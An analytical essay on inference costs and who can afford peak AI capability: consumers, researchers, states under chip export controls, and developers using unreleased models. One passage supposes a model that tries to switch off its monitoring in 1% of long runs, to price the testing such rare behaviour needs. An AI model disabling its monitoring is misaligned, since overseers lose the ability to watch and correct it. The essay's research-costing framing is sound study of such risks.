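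The harm to those left out of a restricted release therefore depends on who else gets the model. A software company that isn't on the Mythos list is no less secure as long as attackers don't have the model either. It becomes less secure if an attacker gets a comparable model before it does. It may also lose business to partners on the list, whose products are better protected. Leicht estimates their head start at two months by late May.

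### Opponents who can spread the cost

In *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, Frazier (2026) fears that justice will favour whoever has the largest AI budget. He imagines Maria, a taqueria owner in Texas. Her landlord uses AI to draft an eviction notice and her insurer uses it to deny her claim, while her free chatbot stops after five exchanges.

Frazier's evidence doesn't show that Maria needs peak capability. He cites a finding that law professors preferred AI answers to complex legal questions over answers from other law professors 75% of the time. If an affordable model can answer that well, a modest subscription might be enough for her. He also cites the benefit of having a lawyer, but the difference between having a lawyer and having none is much bigger than the difference between an expensive model and a cheap one.

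The landlord probably wouldn't buy a peak run for one eviction either. In the earlier example, a $2,000 run was worth buying only if success was worth more than $6,650. But an insurer can use one $2,000 analysis of a policy clause against 10,000 claimants, for 20 cents each. A claimant who buys the same analysis pays the full $2,000 for one case. So the imbalance is likely to be greatest when one party fights many similar cases against people who each fight only one.

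Claimants could reduce this disadvantage by pooling their money. A legal charity could pay for the analysis once and give it to everyone with the same policy. If each client needed a separate peak run, at $2,000 apiece, the charity would need $2 million to serve 1,000 clients. Giving each of them fifty ordinary answers, at ten cents per answer, would cost $5,000 in total.

### What studies of AI use measure

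People with higher incomes use AI much more. According to the Russian news site Lenta.ru, the Financial Times reported in April 2026 that over 60% of well-paid respondents in the US and UK used AI daily, compared with 16% of the less well paid. The economist Daron Acemoglu, quoted in the same article, said that using the models takes a certain level of education, some skill in abstract and quantitative analysis, and familiarity with computers. If he is right, giving everyone the same budget would leave much of the gap in place.

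AI use also differs between countries. Ferra.ru's *Создатели Claude предупредили, что ИИ только усилит разрыв между богатыми и бедными* (2026) reports that Anthropic analysed more than two million conversations with Claude and found that rich countries were adopting AI much faster than poor ones, with no sign of the gap closing. Microsoft found that the "global north" was adopting AI almost twice as fast as the "global south".

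The evidence on firm size is thinner. Frazier cites Microsoft's estimate that 80% of Fortune 500 companies use AI agents, but gives no comparable figure for small firms. Large firms also limit their staff's access, as Uber does with its monthly cap. Fortune (2026) quotes Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, who says his team's computing costs are "far beyond" the cost of its employees. An engineer at a giant company may therefore have a smaller token budget than a rich hobbyist.

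None of these studies measures access to peak modes. They count people or firms that use AI at all, or use it every day, so someone who asks a free chatbot for a recipe each morning counts the same as someone who runs a thousand agents. Ramp's spending data come closer, because they show that heavy use is concentrated. Firms at the 99th percentile spend about 12 times as much per employee as those at the 90th. But the data don't show whether a firm spent the money on a few very hard problems or on millions of easy ones. A better study would compare inference per task across incomes, firm sizes and countries.

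### Researchers who can't check the results

Universities and safety organisations have an extra problem because research often requires repeating an expensive run many times. Epoch's test of Astra on 68 Erdős problems must have cost about $37,000 at the correct prices. A university group would need a similar sum to reproduce it, and the same again for each additional model.

Rare behaviour is even more expensive to study. Suppose a safety researcher wants to know whether a model tries to switch off its monitoring, and it does so in 1% of long runs. She needs 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing this at least once, since 1 − 0.99<sup>299</sup> is about 0.95. Those runs would cost about $16,700 at $56 each, or $598,000 at $2,000 each. Checking a fix would take at least as many runs again. She could save money by testing at a lower effort setting, but the model might behave differently.

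Ord sees expensive early systems as a chance to study AI before it spreads, but studying them would also be expensive. In the interview, he imagines a human-level system that costs $10,000 an hour when it first appears. At that price, a hundred hours of testing would cost $1 million.

OpenAI forbids Pro subscribers to extract data automatically, which rules out most large experiments on a flat-fee subscription, so researchers have to pay by the token. If a developer offers a model only to chosen partners, other researchers can't use it, whatever their budget. For the most expensive modes, outsiders may have to rely on tests by the developers and by the few organisations with large budgets or early access.

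### Do most people need the best model?

Many people may never need peak capability. Axios reports that nearly half of US adults use AI chatbots, most commonly to look up basic information. OpenAI sells a small model, GPT-6 Luna, for one-hundredth of GPT-6 Astra's price per token. US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned in November 2026 that small firms might fall behind rivals that can keep investing in advanced AI. But he also said that competition had kept access "fairly broad" and that small firms could meet many of their needs with less advanced models, according to The Tribune's *Fed Governor Barr warns AI market concentration could widen inequality*.

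Cheap models do a lot to reduce the absolute loss for those who can't afford peak capability, and will do more as prices fall, but they do little to reduce the disadvantage relative to those who can. Leicht notes that efficiency gains may make this year's best model very cheap next year without making next year's best model cheap. Wheeler, in *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'*, also warns that falling prices alone won't close the gap.

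A second defence of expensive plans is that their buyers pay for the development of models that others later use. Ord thinks this depends on how many customers move up when the price rises tenfold. Suppose 1,000 people pay $20 a month, which brings in $20,000. If a fifth of them would pay $200, that plan brings in $40,000, and if a fifth of those would pay $2,000, that plan brings in $80,000. If only a twentieth move up each time, the $200 and $2,000 plans bring in $10,000 and $5,000. OpenAI has added a $500 plan and reopened its $200 plan to new subscribers, which suggests healthy demand but doesn't show that the plans are profitable, because their subscribers probably also use the most computing power.

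Buyers can also share what they learn, such as by publishing a proof or repairing a flaw in widely used software. But OpenAI's terms forbid Pro subscribers to share their accounts or resell access, so they can't let others ask questions of their own. Litigants and traders also have strong reasons to keep good answers secret.

### Has unequal access become a political issue?

Soon after OpenAI announced its o3 model, Leicht wrote in *The Politics of Inference Scaling* that he wasn't sure unequal access to the best models would do much harm, since that depended on how far affordable models lagged behind. But he thought it would be easy to tell a story about a tech elite planning to take everyone else's jobs with its gigantic, expensive AI systems. He expected groups that feared losing work to exploit this story, and warned safety campaigners against adopting it. He also expected more interest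 in having the state provide AI.

Access to advanced AI is now a subject of public debate. Axios wrote of a "class divide" in AI in July 2026. In August, Mark Zuckerberg's *The Future is for Everyone* named access to superintelligence as one of the defining questions of the age. Frazier and O'Malley took up the question within weeks.

But the people raising concerns about access aren't the ones Leicht expected. Frazier and O'Malley want more people to use AI, and Zuckerberg runs a company that sells it. People worried about work have mostly focused on jobs rather than access. *Economists, tech leaders warn AI could bring ‘large-scale job displacement’* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that more than 200 economists, researchers and tech leaders issued that warning in July. They called for AI that complements workers and for gains that benefit society, which is a broader demand than access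 to the best models. The weekend before, hundreds of protesters in San Francisco had carried signs that read "Stop the AI race", so they weren't asking for wider access either.

O'Malley asks in his subtitle whether access to compute could be a new cause for the left, which suggests it wasn't yet established as one in September. Most of this evidence comes from commentators and executives, and it doesn't show that voters care.

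Leicht's early essay also focused mostly on price. By May 2026 he expected security concerns and US government control to restrict access as well. He still thought everyone had practically unlimited access to frontier AI, and described the end of the "Andy Warhol era" as a future danger, whereas Ord had said in 2025 that the era was already over. They differed because Ord was considering the price of the best service, and Leicht whether it was available to anyone who could pay. In May 2026 most models still were, but Mythos was not.

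### What would it cost to widen access?

Frazier wants Congress to create a "Token Floor". The Treasury would buy tokens in bulk from certified providers, and every American would receive a monthly allowance to spend on any certified model. The money would come from a levy on the revenue of large model companies or from the Universal Service Fund, which already supports broadband access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has proposed giving every citizen a monthly share of a future GPT model. Frazier prefers the Token Floor because Altman's plan would leave one company in control.

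The cost depends on the size of the allowance, which Frazier doesn't specify. At $20 a month for about 340 million people, it would be $82 billion a year at list prices. Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $108 billion, so funding the allowance with a levy on those two companies would take about three-quarters of their revenue. Buying in bulk might cost much less. At Anthropic's gross margin of 85%, tokens that sell for $20 cost about $3 to produce, so buying them at cost would bring the total down to $12 billion a year. But a company that can already sell all its capacity at full price has little reason to sell at that price.

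Twenty dollars would buy about 200 ordinary answers from Claude Fable 5.2, or 16,000 from Haiku, but would not cover a single $56 agent run. The allowance would reduce absolute losses on everyday questions, but it would not put Maria on equal terms with her insurer. If the law let people combine their allowances, 100 claimants could buy a $2,000 run together.

The industry has so far put its money into causes other than research credits. In June, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon helped to raise $500 million for RAISE US, which retrains workers, according to Axios. CBS News' *5 takeaways from Zuckerberg's essay on his vision for superintelligence* reports that Meta plans a fund, reportedly worth $1 billion, for communities where it builds data centres. Spent on research credits, the $500 million would pay for 250,000 peak runs at $2,000 each, enough to repeat the search for rare behaviour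 described above about 840 times.

Public computing centres could give researchers access to models without a provider's mark-up, but only to models whose weights the centres can obtain, and these tend to be less capable than the best closed ones. By Epoch's estimates, a rack of 72 GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6 could support about 11,400 simultaneous streams with short contexts but only about 290 with long ones. A university with one such rack could answer thousands of students' ordinary questions at once, or run about three long-context tasks that each need 100 streams.

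Goodman (2026) argues in *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* that giving everyone access to superintelligence won't empower them if a few companies monopolise computing power. She cites a report that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle together own more than 70% of the world's AI compute.

Governments could require providers to reserve capacity for researchers and charities, which would help with queues as well as prices. One per cent of the long-context capacity in Epoch's May estimate would support about 1,430 tasks at 100 streams each. When chips are scarce, though, reserving streams leaves fewer for paying customers.

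Zuckerberg proposes instead that Meta offer free versions to billions of people and auction extra compute to those who want more. He says the auction would direct scarce capacity to whatever people collectively find most valuable. But bids depend on wealth as well as need. A hedge fund might bid $10,000 for a slight edge over its rivals, while a legal charity with an urgent case could afford only $500. Frazier objects that an auction doesn't guarantee anyone access.

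To protect start-ups that depend on a competitor's model, Ramzanali and Wheeler would bar providers from unjustly discriminating in price, speed or quality of service to hold back competitors. This rule would cost taxpayers little and address a barrier that subsidies can't remove. It would be hard to apply to partner lists like the one for Mythos, because a provider can argue that it left a competitor out for security reasons.

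## What do states gain from large inference capacity?

An intelligence agency could use AI to read intercepted messages, a cyber command to look for flaws in software, a national laboratory to plan experiments, and a tax office to check returns. If a model needed little inference to give its best answers, any government with a copy could do all this at the highest quality on a modest number of chips. If it needs 100 times more, the number of chips a government has limits how much of this work it can do at that quality.

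Some of these jobs need far more capacity than others. A tax office with 10 million returns could ask Claude Fable 5.2 one ten-cent question about each for $1 million. A $56 agent run on each return would cost $560 million, so the office would probably save agent runs for large or suspicious cases. An intelligence agency finds it harder to choose, because it often has to read a message closely to know whether it matters. A state that wants to protect its hospitals, power grid and armed forces from cyberattacks has to search all their software for vulnerabilities, and search again after every update.

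A state can also gain power over others. If foreigners depend on chips it hosts or licenses, the state can decide who uses them and for how long.

### Location, ownership and access in a crisis

The number of chips in a country can differ from the number its companies own and the number it could count on in a crisis. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. Five large American companies owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025. Owners often rent their chips to others, and most leading developers don't own the chips they use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, for example, used 10–15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025.

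The difference between using computing power and controlling it matters most when countries fall out. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. In a crisis, Malaysia could cut off electricity to the data centres it hosts, Megaspeed could cancel the contracts, and Washington could block replacement chips. China has no such control over the machines, even though its firms use them.

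A government has the most control over chips within its own borders, because it can order their owners to serve it first. In a long crisis, it loses some of this capacity as chips fail or become outdated. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

### The United States and China

The table compares the two countries using Epoch AI's estimates. One H100-equivalent is the peak computing speed of one Nvidia H100 chip.

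| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI compute added since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
| Main chip designer's output in 2026, in H100-equivalents | 23 million (Nvidia) | 880,000 (Huawei) |
| AI revenue of leading developers | 100 (OpenAI and Anthropic) | About 10 (six firms) |
| Best models since 2023 | At the frontier | Seven months behind on average |

Epoch estimated in May that chips with about 40% of the world's AI computing power could run 143,000 long-context tasks at once, with 100 streams each. If all other chips performed equally well, and total capacity were divided according to the shares in the table, chips in the United States could run about 257,000 such tasks at once and chips in China about 36,000. China's capacity is more than enough to find one proof or one software flaw, but the United States has an advantage in work that has to cover everything,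 such as checking all the software a country depends on.

The real Chinese figure could be higher or lower. Federal Reserve (2026) data on China's computing clusters include only verified systems, so its staff treat the numbers as lower bounds. But H100-equivalents don't account for memory, which limits long agent runs and is Huawei's main bottleneck. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, but only about 26 times as many H100-equivalents. The gap in inference capacity may therefore be wider than the gap in computing speed, although Epoch expects the memory ratio to fall to 11 by 2028.

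Huawei has adapted its chips to the shortage of fast memory. It uses slower, more plentiful memory in the Ascend 950PR, which is designed for processing input, and reserves the fast memory for the 950DT, which is better suited to generating output. At an assumed price of $20,000, the 950DT offers about as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. But Epoch expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 of them in 2026, compared with 5.9 million Nvidia chips of all types.

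Chinese developers also have much less revenue to spend on chips. If the six firms' 10% share applied to the $105 billion of annualised revenue that Epoch AI (2026) reports for OpenAI and Anthropic in August, they would together earn about $10 billion a year, roughly a quarter of the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre. However, revenue understates how much Chinese models are used, because they charge much less per token. Chinese firms can also pay for chips with income from other businesses or help from the state.

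### How many chips did smugglers bring in?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's. Smuggled chips would make up about a fifth of China's compute at the low end of the range and more than half at the high end.

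Epoch estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways, one based on diversions from the legal supply chain and the other on sales to Chinese buyers. For the first estimate, it added up alleged cases from indictments and news investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered that figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers by the estimated sales of each and added an allowance for buyers who bypass them. Epoch ran both calculations many times, drawing each input at random from its plausible range. The medians were 530,000 for the first method and 700,000 for the second, and Epoch combined the two sets of results.

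The estimate of how many chips were smuggled into China depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators detect. Half the alleged total is 141,000 H100-equivalents. If that many reached China, the true total would be 1.41 million if investigators detect 10% of smuggling, 564,000 if they detect 25%, which is Epoch's median assumption, and 176,000 if they detect 80%. Two cases, involving Megaspeed and employees of the server maker Supermicro, make up almost 90% of the alleged total, and many of the allegations have not yet been proven in court.

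The published range may be too narrow. Averaging two estimates reduces the uncertainty if their errors are independent, but both of Epoch's draw on some of the same reporting. Two earlier estimates, from the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) and the newsletter ChinaTalk, are broadly similar but add little support, because Epoch modelled its count of sellers on the CNAS estimate and ChinaTalk built on the same CNAS work. Trade records are more independent. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with smuggling.

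### Do export controls matter more for inference?

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that national chip totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips in one laboratory to match American training runs. It estimates that the largest of these runs use about 100,000 chips and argues that China has enough to match them, even though it is far behind the United States in total chips.

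Inference makes a country's total number of chips more important. A country with a tenth as many chips as its rival could in principle train the same model once by taking ten times as long, but it could then run only a tenth as many peak-quality tasks each day. This is a good reason to expect export controls to have more effect as inference grows. CFR, which supports the controls, adds that China's demand for compute is growing exponentially.

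The record so far is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, a modest gap for a country with so much less compute. Fortune (2026) reports that six of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter at one point in July were Chinese. This doesn't show that China has ample inference capacity, because companies elsewhere can download open-weight Chinese models and run them on their own chips.

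Ord reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about export controls. Far more companies can supply inference than can host a giant training run, so he expects chip controls and customer checks to become less effective at limiting the spread of AI. Both arguments can be right, because a shortage of chips hurts a country more when every use of AI needs them, but the country can make up for the shortage more easily by renting chips elsewhere.

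Chinese firms already rent remote access to AI chips on a large scale. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips after Nvidia row* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Epoch's smuggling estimate doesn't include these rented chips.

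Inference capacity rented abroad is less useful to the Chinese state than to Chinese companies. A company can run a shopping assistant from Malaysia, but an intelligence agency would be reckless to send its secrets there. The agency could also lose access in a crisis, when it would need the capacity most.

### American controls in late 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could generally rent chips abroad that it couldn't import. The US Commerce Department restricted this with a rule that took effect on 19 November.

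| Route | US position |
|---|---|
| Most advanced chips shipped to China | Banned |
| Somewhat weaker chips shipped to China | Licences case by case since January 2026 |
| Chips anywhere that serve Chinese companies | Licence needed above a computing threshold |
| Chips shipped to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence needed, except for US-headquartered recipients that file reports |
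| Chips shipped to the United Arab Emirates | Licence usually needed, approval presumed |

Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* equates this to about 750 H100s. Epoch's smuggling figures count one of Nvidia's newer B200 chips as about 2.5 H100s, so 750 H100s equal roughly four racks of 72 B200s. By the earlier estimates for a rack running Kimi K2.6, that would support about 46,000 streams with short contexts but only 1,200 with long ones, enough for 12 tasks at 100 streams each. A Chinese firm could therefore run a sizeable chat service without a licence, but could do very little work at peak capability.

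The rule also covers data centres that train or supply models for restricted companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Chip suppliers must ask foreign data centres who their customers are. If a data centre won't answer, the rule presumes the supplier knew it needed a licence.

Enforcement will test Ord's prediction. The threshold applies across linked data centres, including those that share work digitally. But a company might rent 700 H100s at each of 20 sites, 14,000 in total, without anyone realising that the sites were working together. Scattered sites like these would suit inference much better than training. Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence, so there is little evidence yet of how well the rule works.

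Direct sales could matter just as much. HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* reports that by 11 May 2026 the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips for China, about a quarter of the number requested. An H200 counts as roughly one H100 under the rule, so full delivery would add at least as much computing power as Huawei's output for 2026. But in July the official in charge of the controls said very few had arrived, and China had at first blocked imports.

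The same department refused requests by ByteDance and Alibaba for more than 1.1 million chips in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. If those chips were similar to the ones it approved, this was a strange choice in terms of state power, because Beijing would control chips in China in a crisis, while Washington and the host countries would have some control over chips in Southeast Asia.

### Countries that depend on others

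Most countries have neither leading models nor many chips. Leicht described a common European plan to let the major AI powers train the models, then either run free ones or buy access at competitive prices. He argued that inference scaling ruins this plan, because a country can't be an independent "model importer" without enough compute to run what it imports. He also saw no way to build "strategic intelligence reserves" like oil reserves, since a government can't store answers to questions that haven't come up yet. He expected policymakers to respond by demanding more AI sovereignty, meaning AI that a country can run without another's permission.

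Sovereignty seems to be a matter of degree, though Leicht treats it as all or nothing. Suppose a country buys 10,000 GB200 chips for a national computing centre. At $40,000 each, roughly Epoch's price for the newer B300, the chips alone would cost $400 million. By the same estimates for Kimi K2.6, they could support about 1.6 million short-context streams or 40,000 long-context ones. The centre could give many officials and students an everyday assistant, or run about 400 long-context tasks at 100 streams each.

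Four hundred tasks would be far too few for a national economy, but they could cover a cybersecurity agency's most urgent searches and several research projects. Chips already in the country would keep working if foreign suppliers cut the country off, so they are a kind of reserve. The centre would still need a model. A government can keep an open-weight model indefinitely, but it can use the best closed models only on terms that their developers and the US government accept, as customers of Claude Fable 5 found in June 2026.

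Some governments get models before the public, mainly for testing. In late 2024, the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) and its American counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. Governments can also get models that the public never gets, such as Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies that Anthropic announced in June 2025. Allies have no guarantee of similar treatment, as the first partner list for Claude Mythos showed. Early testing can warn a government about what a model can do, but it doesn't provide the capacity to use that model across its ministries.

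## What can developers do with inference budgets the public does not see?

Governments and companies that depend on someone else's model get only the versions its developer chooses to offer, while the developer can use the model earlier and much more heavily. A developer's use of a model inside the company is called internal deployment, whether or not the model is released. Staff might use it to write code, run experiments or produce training data for the next model. Outsiders usually don't see how much this use costs or what it produces.

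### What developers have that customers don't

A developer can run its own models at cost rather than at list price. At Anthropic's average gross margin of 85%, a peak run that sells for $2,000 costs the company about $300 in computing, so a team there could make six runs for what a customer pays for one. But this discount shrinks when chips are scarce. If Anthropic has to turn a customer away to make the run, it also gives up $1,700 of profit, which brings the run's total cost to $2,000.

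Developers also set their own usage limits. A subscriber to OpenAI's $500 plan can run out of GPT-6 Pro messages for the week, while the company's researchers can use as much as their managers allow. Researchers can also try new models before the public. In 2025 Willison quoted an OpenAI researcher who wrote that people at a leading developer usually know "where frontier capabilities are months before anyone else". But the researcher was announcing a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which had surprised even many colleagues.

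When a project is urgent, a developer can move chips from serving customers to its own work. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and inference in 2025. Moving a tenth of the inference share at the end of that year would have given its researchers about 87,000 more H100-equivalents. Customers might have noticed only slower answers or tighter usage limits.

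Some chips are harder for a developer to reassign. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that a developer may not control the machines that cloud companies use to serve its models. These machines made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's total compute in 2025.

### How much compute do the largest developers use?

Epoch's estimates cover all the computing power that five developers used for research, training and inference at the end of 2025, whether they owned the chips or rented them.

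| Developer | H100-equivalents, median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The five developers' medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone had sold over 13 million by then, so the five developers used less than half of the world's AI computing power.

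The OpenAI estimate is based on the company's statement that it used 1.9 gigawatts, which Epoch AI converted into a number of chips using Nvidia's sales. The Anthropic estimate is weaker because it is based mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that its rival had 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference. Epoch allowed for a larger error in the Anthropic estimate.

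Anthropic's spending has since risen sharply. Epoch AI puts it at nearly $10 billion for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

These totals include the cost of serving customers. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference for customers. But the research and development figure combines training with private inference, such as running agents that write code or models that generate training data. None of these sources shows how much a developer spends on private inference alone.

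By Anthropic's own count, about 30,000 agents ran at once on its main internal platform. On the earlier estimates for Kimi K2.6, a rack of 72 GB200 chips can run about 290 long-context streams, so 30,000 agents would need about 103 racks, or 19,000 H100-equivalents. If Claude costs 3.75 times as much to run as Kimi, which was Epoch's guess for GPT-5.5, they would need about 71,000 H100-equivalents. That is 6% of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, so the company could run a very large number of agents internally without taking much capacity from its customers.

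If 30,000 agents ran day and night, they would work as many hours as 126,000 people with 40-hour weeks. Anthropic's figure doesn't show whether the agents ran day and night or how useful their work was.

### Seven hundred manuscripts from an unreleased model

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, from a model that nobody outside the company could buy. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each family answers one problem, OpenAI published results for about one problem in 11.

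All these figures come from OpenAI, which published neither its prompts nor the compute used on each problem, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI says that nearly every manuscript came from one prompt to one agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, thinks people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. The three-hour average also leaves out the failures, which took up nearly all the money in Epoch's test on the Erdős problems. A few results, including one on the Riemann zeta function, didn't follow OpenAI's standard procedure, so they may have needed far more compute.

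Zvi quotes an earlier OpenAI claim that the tokens for its ten results of August would cost about $2,000 at the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, or $200 each. At that rate, all 4,000 problems would cost roughly $800,000. OpenAI spends $50 billion a year on compute, which is about $800,000 every eight and a half minutes. Even if the true cost was ten times higher, a rich foundation could have paid it. The manuscripts are therefore better evidence of the advantage of a private model than of a huge private budget.

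OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, shows the advantage of a large budget more clearly. In September the company announced that the same unreleased model had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize problems worth $1 million each. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that, by OpenAI's account, finding the solution took about 88 hours, and formalising and checking it took another 17. e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal*, a Czech article based on a business newsletter, reports that about 10,000 agents cooperated. If they all ran throughout the 88 hours, they worked about 880,000 hours in total, as many as a person working full time would in about 440 years.

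Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the same problem, alleged that OpenAI accessed their data and used their ideas. They also claimed that it spent about $15 million on computing, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*. OpenAI denied the accusations. The spending claim works out to about $17 per agent-hour, which isn't absurd, but the $15 million figure comes from rivals, one of whom, Alpöge, works for Anthropic. Few universities could spend that much on one problem.

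Public models may be able to reproduce some private results. In May, another unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică*, a study published in *PNAS* in November found that GPT-5.5 Pro could reproduce the disproof on its own in eight attempts. But the researchers already knew that an AI could solve the problem. It is much less clear whether public models could match the October results.

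### What has anyone verified?

The day after the October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company also revised 14 others. By late November, about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each of the 372 families has one main result, that would be about 156 results. Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

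A Lean proof is strong evidence for a paper's theorem only if the code states the same theorem. Anders Hansen of Cambridge University and his colleagues found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't match the paper it came with, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen believes the code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI accepts that its models may have produced two proofs.

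Lean can't check whether a result is new or interesting either. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found only seven relevant and one formally verified.

Understanding the proofs takes humans even longer. The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote the next day that the proof had a Lean certificate, but that humans had apparently understood almost none of the new proofs so far.

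OpenAI was more secretive about its next major claim. On 26 October it announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically consistent, but it gave the 1,147-page proof only to five physicists. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they accepted the result on 10 November after checking that the Lean code matched the problem, though they didn't claim to fully understand the written proof. They released the proof later that month. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Peter Woit of Columbia University rejected the claim that the proof solves half of the Millennium Prize problem on Yang–Mills theory. He also complained that a month of secrecy had prevented experts from challenging the claim.

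### How private inference can improve the next model

A developer can also use private inference to train a better model. Researchers call the heavy spending that produces better answers amplification, and training a model to give those answers directly distillation. Iterated distillation repeats the cycle with each improved model:

*M*<sub>*n*+1</sub> = distil(amplify(*M*<sub>*n*</sub>))

Suppose an ordinary answer costs 1.5 cents to compute, and the developer spends 100 times as much on each of a million answers, for a one-time cost of $1.5 million. If the distilled model then gives equally good answers for 1.5 cents, each use saves $1.485 compared with the long reasoning, so the investment pays for itself after about a million uses. This ignores the cost of training and optimistically assumes that distillation loses nothing.

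AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that combined a neural network with a search procedure, shows how far the cycle can go. The search amplified the network's ability. Ord writes that in each round the program played 25,000 games against itself, and DeepMind then trained the network to predict the search's moves and each game's result.

The program played 29 million games in 40 days, which implies about 1,160 rounds, or one every 50 minutes. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Within 72 hours it was beating that version 100 games to none.

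Its final Elo rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. In the Elo system, a player rated *D* points below an opponent should score this share of the points:

1/(1 + 10<sup>*D*/400</sup>)

For a gap of 2,130 points, that is about one win in 211,000 games, if the formula still holds for a gap this large. But the network's rating without search, 3,055, is roughly the level of a human professional, and the network had begun by playing at random. The cycle had therefore stored a great deal of skill in the weights.

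### What is known about language models?

The rules of Go determine who won, so the result of a game can be checked perfectly. Among language model tasks, proofs in Lean and programs with good tests come closest to this. A developer could let a model attempt thousands of such problems, keep the answers that pass, and train the next model on them. Essays and legal arguments have no such check, so the next model might learn the earlier model's mistakes along with its better answers.

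Some evidence suggests that developers have tried at least part of the cycle of amplification and distillation. Ord cites reports that OpenAI may have used many runs of o1 to generate training data for o3, which would be one round. xAI reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training, but Ord saw no significant gain in performance.

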